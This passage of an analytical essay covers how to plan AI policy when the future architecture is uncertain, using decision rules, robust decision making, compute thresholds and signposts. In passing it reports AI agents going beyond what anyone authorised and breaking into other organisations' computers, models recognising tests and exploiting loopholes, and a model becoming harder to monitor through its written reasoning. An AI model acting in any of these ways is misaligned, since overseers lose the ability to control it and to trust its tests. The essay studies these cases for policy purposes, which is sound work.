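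| True of most designs under a stated selection process | Most of the money ends up with gamblers who stake a fifth | Whether developers and markets select in that way |

Claims that hold for every design come from logic and physics. Genewein and colleagues list several limits of this kind, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, say, cure ageing. Such claims are certain, but they rule out little of what forecasters worry about.

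Instrumental convergence is a claim about systems with lasting goals. It affects estimates of how dangerous such systems would be if people built them, but not estimates of how likely people are to build them. Two forecasters who accept it completely can still disagree about the overall danger if they disagree about that likelihood.

The power-seeking theorems rely on an assumed selection process as well as a stated property, because their conclusion covers only "most" reward functions. They assume that every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely. Real training makes some arrangements much more likely than others, so power-seeking may be more or less common than the theorems suggest.

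### The ideal agent and what developers built

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* is the fullest alternative to the ideal-agent picture. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI services can provide superhuman abilities in every field without anyone building a single superhuman agent. Each service would have a bounded task, a limited budget and a deadline, and one of the services would be developing new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself in pursuit of its own goals, because researchers would automate their work one task at a time. Drexler thought agents were possible, but that people could choose whether to build them and that services could help control them.

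The usual objection is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because having a human approve every step is slow and expensive. An agent can also choose which data to collect and which experiments to run, so it may learn faster.

Drexler and Branwen were each partly right. The chatbots that followed ChatGPT behaved much like services, answering one request at a time and pursuing no project of their own between requests. But Drexler pictured many specialised systems, and instead a few general models did the translating, programming and tutoring. Companies then turned those models into agents that work for hours or days towards a set objective, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. Meanwhile, AI research has become partly automated in roughly the way Drexler described, with people still setting the priorities.

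Another dispute concerns whether AI systems would grasp what people want. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a man asking a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, and the explosion throws her out. Yudkowsky meant to show that human wishes contain far more conditions than anyone could write down. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, pointed out that GPT-4 could judge such cases about as well as most people. He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected it to be very hard to get a usable function that ranks outcomes as humans would. Language models now came close to providing one, so Barnett thought the MIRI researchers should become more optimistic.

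Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want but not care. Earlier texts support them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine that knows its programmers meant something else but pursues the goal they gave it. The critics also doubted that a model's judgement would hold up if a much stronger system searched for outcomes that the model rated highly but people would hate.

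Barnett had anticipated the first reply. His claim was only about whether people could specify what they want, which is narrower than his critics made it, and there has been good progress on that since 2007. Developers can now ask one model whether another's plan is acceptable, without first writing down every condition. That removes one obstacle, but it doesn't make the model that made the plan motivated to follow the advice. The record on motives is less encouraging. In 2026 leading developers disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents went beyond what anyone had authorised, and some broke into other organisations' computers.

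People who reason from ideal agents can fairly claim that commercial pressure pushed developers into building goal-directed systems, and that some of these systems took forbidden steps because doing so helped with a task. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior in a capable planner that gives too little weight to obedience. But the theory didn't predict how developers would arrive at such systems. General ability first appeared in models trained to predict text, which lacked the lasting goals the argument assumes, and AIXI played little part in their design.

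Their critics can claim that intelligence has proved separable from lasting goals, and that understanding human wishes was much easier than many people feared. They can also claim that breaking rules to complete an assigned task doesn't show that an agent has a lasting goal of its own. But they can't treat the early chatbots as evidence about agents, because those chatbots were reassuring in that they didn't pursue objectives for long, and developers have been changing that. An agent that works on one objective for a month has, during that month, much the same reason to avoid interruption as an agent with a permanent goal.

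## Deciding when the probabilities stay disputed

Careful forecasters assign different probabilities to the same designs, even after considering the evidence from brains, evolution, psychology and ideal agents. More research may not resolve their disagreement before somebody has to act. A legislature writing AI rules in 2027 will have to do so while experts still disagree about which systems the rules will apply to.

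Uncertain decisions are much easier when the odds are known. A casino doesn't know where the ball will land, but it knows that 18 of the 37 pockets on a European roulette wheel are red, and it can set its payouts accordingly. Economists call this *risk*. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has worked for decades on decisions where nobody has such figures. Its summary *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Both problems arise with AI, since experts disagree about which designs are coming and about what a given safeguard would do to a design that nobody has built.

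### A range instead of a number

Someone who doesn't trust any single number can use *imprecise probability*, which represents her beliefs by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has complete and consistent opinions, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. If the members give language models probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9, her probability is that whole range. When evidence arrives, each member updates by the ordinary rules.

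Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, is the classic case for using ranges of probabilities. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". They avoid unknown odds both times, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that red is more probable. Yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "blue or yellow" implies that blue is more probable than red. A range can fit both choices, since red has a probability of 1/3 and blue can have any from 0 to 2/3. Some economists reply that people simply suspect a trick when a stranger offers a bet on hidden odds.

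A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 throws gets a 0.5 probability of heads, and so does a bent coin that nobody has thrown. Defenders of single numbers point out that the difference shows up when more evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule, a head on the next throw raises the tested coin's probability to about 0.505 and the untested coin's to 0.67. But a minister who reads only "0.5" can't tell whether it is based on many observations or none.

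Averaging the opinions of a panel can create a belief that nobody on it holds. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 1/3 to a new AI paradigm by 2040 and 1/3 to a treaty on AI, while another gives 2/3 to each. Both think the two events are unrelated, so the first puts the chance of both happening at 1/9 and the second at 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 0.28. But the panel's average for each event is 1/2, so if the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1/4. The averaged forecast therefore implies that the paradigm and the treaty are connected.

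The best argument for using a single probability is that people have to act, and their actions should be consistent. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who offers you two bets, one right after the other, say on whether it will rain tomorrow. The first costs you $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability for rain will take at least one, because the first bet is worth taking if that probability is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40. But if your probability is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, neither bet is clearly good, and most rules for choosing with ranges allow you to refuse both, which Elga finds absurd. You could avoid this by always betting as if your probability were the midpoint of the range,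 but then you would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and the range was supposed to prevent that false precision.

A government could make the same mistake. It might refuse to fund safeguards for language models because another design may replace those models, then refuse to fund general safeguards because language models may last, and end up with neither kind.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. With the rain bets, she could see in advance that the pair guarantees $5 and plan to take both. Elga's example seems a good reason to judge policies together, but a weaker reason to invent a precise weight for each AI design, because choosing well often doesn't require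 one.

### Three policies in three worlds

In this invented example, a government considers three possible futures: language models persist, agents built on world models replace them, or the leading systems have a design that nobody has thought of. Policy A relies on safeguards tied to language models, policy B on measures that work for any design, and policy C on a mixture. The figures are losses, including the cost of each policy, so lower is better.

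| Policy | Language models persist | World-model agents | Unknown design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tied to language models | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| B: design-neutral | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| C: mixture | 20 | 40 | 55 |

The standard rule is to choose the policy with the lowest *expected loss*, which is the average of its losses weighted by the probability of each world. Suppose the three worlds have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Policy A's expected loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.05 × 90 = 17, compared with 22.75 for C and 30.75 for B, so the government should choose A.

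A government that doesn't trust the weights could use the *minimax* rule, which picks the policy with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 90 for A, 40 for B and 55 for C, so the rule picks B. The rule protects against disaster, but it would still pick B if everyone were 99.9 per cent sure that language models would persist.

A third rule uses *regret*, which is how much more a policy loses in a given world than the best policy for that world would have lost. Policy A is best if language models persist, and B is best in the other two worlds.

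| Policy | Language models persist | World-model agents | Unknown design | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Choosing the smallest maximum regret favours C, which is never the best policy but is always close to it. A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would adopt can change its recommendation. Suppose policy D is such an option, with a loss of 30 if the design is unknown and 100 otherwise. D lowers the best possible loss for an unknown design from 40 to 30, which raises C's largest regret from 15 to 25. B's largest regret stays at 20, so the rule now recommends B instead of C.

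Three reasonable rules give three different answers, so it helps to find out how far the weights must move before A loses. Let p be the probability that language models persist, and divide the rest equally between the other two worlds. The expected losses are then

A: 80 − 70p

B: 37.5 − 7.5p

C: 47.5 − 27.5p

Policies A and C are equally good when 42.5p = 32.5, or p ≈ 0.76. A is best above that, C is best between 0.5 and 0.76, and B is best below 0.5. The forecaster can judge A without knowing how to divide the remaining probability, because the value of p at which A and C are equally good stays between 0.75 and 0.78 however she divides it.

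For these policies, this largely settles the dispute over single probabilities. Elga is right that a choice amounts to a bet, since adopting A makes sense only for someone who thinks language models have at least a three in four chance of lasting. But people who put that chance at 0.8 and 0.95 can agree to adopt A without agreeing on a figure. If estimates range from 0.6 to 0.9, C has a lower expected loss than B at every value, so the government can rule out B. Over that range, A's expected loss runs from 17 to 38 and C's from 22.75 to 31. A cautious government would choose C because its maximum expected loss is lower.

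The date also matters, because a rule that will expire in 2030 can rely on language models more than one meant to last until 2040. If we treat the end of the transformer as the end of language models, the earlier estimates based on the transformer's age give p = 0.41 for 2040 if a new design takes a year to scale up, which favours B, and p = 0.5 if it takes five years, which ties B with C. For 2030, a five-year scale-up favours A, because a design discovered now would arrive too late. A one-year scale-up gives p = 0.75, which puts C barely ahead.

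These calculations assume that the policy doesn't affect which world arrives, but it may well do so. At p = 0.7, A's expected loss is 31 and C's is 28.25. If A gave developers a reason to stay with language models and raised p to 0.8, its expected loss would fall to 24, below C's 28.25.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

The table has only three worlds, and somebody made up the losses. *Robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, replaces the three worlds with hundreds or thousands, and puts off the argument about how likely each one is. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, the work goes round in a cycle:

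1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts take a proposed plan and use a computer model to calculate how it performs in many futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They compare the plan with alternatives, revise it to deal with the failures, and start again until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

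The result should be a *robust* plan, one that does well across a wide range of futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007 to check a long-range plan that had ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030 and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors each did little harm alone but together produced the high costs: at least 10 per cent less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and climate change reducing imported water more than expected.

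The analysts then kept the same early investments but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. That cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and water storage, which had 25 failures. Doing everything on the list at once would have prevented nearly all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

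The agency learned from the 120 failures what to worry about, although their number, like other counts of possibilities, doesn't give a probability. People who doubted climate change could also support the revised plan, since most of its extra measures would take effect only if water ran short.

RAND also found that one assumption can decide the result of an analysis. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a programme that helps insurers pay for very large terrorist attacks. Two government agencies had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it, Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND found that the programme would save money at almost any other level of compensation.

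The same procedure can be tried on an AI safeguard. Suppose the plan is for overseers to read each system's written reasoning. On the invented map of designs with 456 remaining combinations, this plan fails in 288, because those systems reason in internal states or in a separate program with explicit rules. Overseers can also read explicit rules, so extending the plan to cover them reduces the failures to 168. The systems in those 168 all reason in internal states, so the next revision is to require developers to give overseers enough access to use probes. Experiments would be needed to find out whether probes work on those designs.

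AI policy has no equivalent of the water agency's computer model, which rested on well-understood facts about rain, pipes and demand. The search also covers only the futures that somebody puts into it. Analysts can partly compensate for this by testing a plan against the failure of each safeguard, without specifying which design causes the failure. A plan that depends on one safeguard with no backup has a weakness, whatever causes that safeguard to fail.

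### Safeguards that depend on the design

Safeguards differ greatly in how much they assume about a system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the approaches that assume the most, since it is designed for language models that do nothing except predict. Such a model could help with research by taking the start of a project and predicting what the researcher would have written a year later. The main danger the paper discusses is that the model might predict the work of a malicious AI instead of a person's. The approach could be quite safe for a pure predictor, but it gives no assurance about the other things the paper says a trained language model might turn out to be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether models would still be pure predictors after reinforcement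 learning, which has since become a much larger part of training.

Reading a model's written reasoning requires less, because the model can have goals of its own as long as it has to work them out in text and doesn't disguise them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which shows that this safeguard can weaken even while AI systems are still language models. The table's loss of 10 for policy A in its best world may therefore be too low.

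Some laws apply to any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whatever its architecture. This approach relies on the assumption that dangerous systems take a lot of computation to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10^26. Bengio and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a model's abilities with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030. A model as capable as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, might then need only 5 × 10^24 and fall below both thresholds.

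Even that range may be too low. The studies they cite estimate that better algorithms bring a gain of about 3 times a year, but the results are consistent with anything from 2 to 6. Over four years, a yearly gain of 2 times compounds to 16, 3 to 81 and 6 to about 1,300. A new paradigm could bring a larger gain than any of these. Legislators can lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but then the laws would also cover many harmless models. A collective of small models might stay under any threshold, because no single training run would be large.

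Tests of behaviour need no theory of what is inside the system. Testers can give the same task to a language model, a world-model agent or a brain emulation and see what it does. But they have to assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often. Testers would also have to keep retesting any system that continues to learn after release.

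Incident reporting depends least on a system's design, since anyone can report that a system broke into a computer without knowing how it works. But a law's definitions can still tie reporting to the design. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, normally within 15 days, but it defines those models by the 10^26 threshold, so developers would not have to report incidents involving a dangerous system trained with less computation. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on the harm. Reporting also comes too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

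Security also works for most designs. Guarded buildings, limits on copying and restricted network access can protect any system stored in large files on expensive machines. They would give much less protection to a design that ran on cheap hardware and whose secret fitted into a ten-page paper.

Other dangerous industries don't rely on such measures alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, all of which combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can give guarantees about a reactor because people designed its parts and know what each is for. An AI model's inner workings come from training, and nobody specifies them, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into architectures that people can prove safe. If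 regulators demanded such proof for the most dangerous uses, they would influence which design wins as well as prepare for it. But nobody may manage to build a provably safe system that can compete, and developers may move to countries without the requirement.

### Published scenarios mostly vary the speed

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses four scenarios for 2030 to cover the range of possible futures. The scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the report considers all four plausible.

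| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do in moments some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants with some memory | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do month-long tasks and learn on the job to some extent | Computer chips, which improved steadily for five decades |
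| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and learn freely in use | DNA sequencing, which got faster and faster through new methods |

The stall already looks unlikely, because it assumes that progress halts soon after 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply during 2026.

The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. Learning and memory also vary, but only as abilities that come with faster progress. No scenario combines rapid progress with reasoning that nobody can read, or slow progress with systems whose goals are easy to find. A government could prepare for all four and still be surprised by a change in design. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend policies, but they consider contingency planning across several scenarios essential. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected.

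The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its scenarios by combining features, as morphological analysis does. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether China is close behind the United States, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed to restrict AI development. The answers can be combined in 512 (2^9) ways. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into ten main stories, and revised the stories with the help of 20 experts. It finished in April 2025.

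None of the nine questions concerns architecture. One is whether a method exists to make AI share its developers' goals even when people can no longer judge its work. Finding such a method could be easy for one design and hopeless for another. Another question counts an openly available model as powerful only if its training took more than 10^27 operations, which would exclude an equally capable model trained with fewer operations.

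The team also decided not to assign probabilities to the scenarios, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. This is reasonable for a workshop and for finding futures in which a plan fails. But the number of scenarios that end badly doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is, because the team left out some worlds it considered plausible but less useful for policy, such as those in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

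### Signposts

A *signpost* is an observation, named in advance, that would show which kind of design is emerging. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching how well systems do on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether new kinds of ability appear. These are good indicators of how fast AI is progressing, but most would look much the same whichever design was emerging. A signpost for designs should be likely to appear if one particular design is emerging and unlikely otherwise. It also needs a deadline, because without one nobody can ever say that it failed to appear.

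These examples are suggestions, and the exact figures matter less than fixing them beforehand.

| Observation | Deadline | Design it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| The ten best general systems on an index chosen today all began by learning to predict text | End of 2028 | Scaled language-model agents |
| A system that plans with a world model learned mainly from video beats the best language-model agents at an independent test of office work | End of 2028 | World-model agents |
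| Two leading developers release models that do as well on hard problems with written reasoning switched off as with it on | End of 2027 | Looped and other networks that reason in internal states |
| A released system keeps a skill it picked up from its users after testers delete all its notes and records | End of 2027 | Networks that keep learning, including brain-like designs |
| A system matches the best model of 2026 with less than a hundredth of its training computation | End of 2028 | A new paradigm, possibly brain-like |
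| A group of agents beats a single agent with the same total computing power at most tasks in a test of research work | End of 2027 | Collectives |
| A regulator approves a general-purpose system because of a formal proof about what it cannot do | End of 2029 | Neural-symbolic hybrids |

The figure chosen for an observation should exceed what ordinary progress is likely to produce. For training computation, even if algorithms improved sixfold every year, the upper end of the range that Bengio and colleagues cite, the saving by the end of 2028 would be about 55-fold, so a hundredfold saving would be hard to explain as ordinary progress. The test for collectives holds computing power constant because a hundred agents with a hundred times the chips will nearly always get more done than one.

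A signpost can change which policy is best. Take again the weights of 0.9 for language models, 0.05 for world-model agents and 0.05 for the unknown design. Suppose the office-work result has a probability of 0.6 if world-model agents are going to take over, and 0.1 in each of the other two cases. The figure for the unknown design is necessarily a guess. If the result appears, the weights become 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. Policy A's expected loss rises from 17 to 27.6 and C's to 26.2, so the government should switch to C. If the deadline passes without the result, the weight on language models rises only from 0.9 to 0.93.

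Some signposts are easier to check than others. Independent testers can delete a system's notes or run it with its written reasoning switched off, if the developer lets them. They usually can't find out how much computation went into training unless the developer publishes it. A government that wants to use training computation as a signpost may have to require developers to disclose it first.

It should also decide in advance what it will do when a signpost appears, as the water agency did with its five-year checks. For instance, if models begin to perform as well without written reasoning, a law that relies on overseers reading that reasoning could require developers to give them access to probe the models' internals within six months. Without such a commitment, the companies that built the new models would have a strong incentive to argue that the signpost didn't count.
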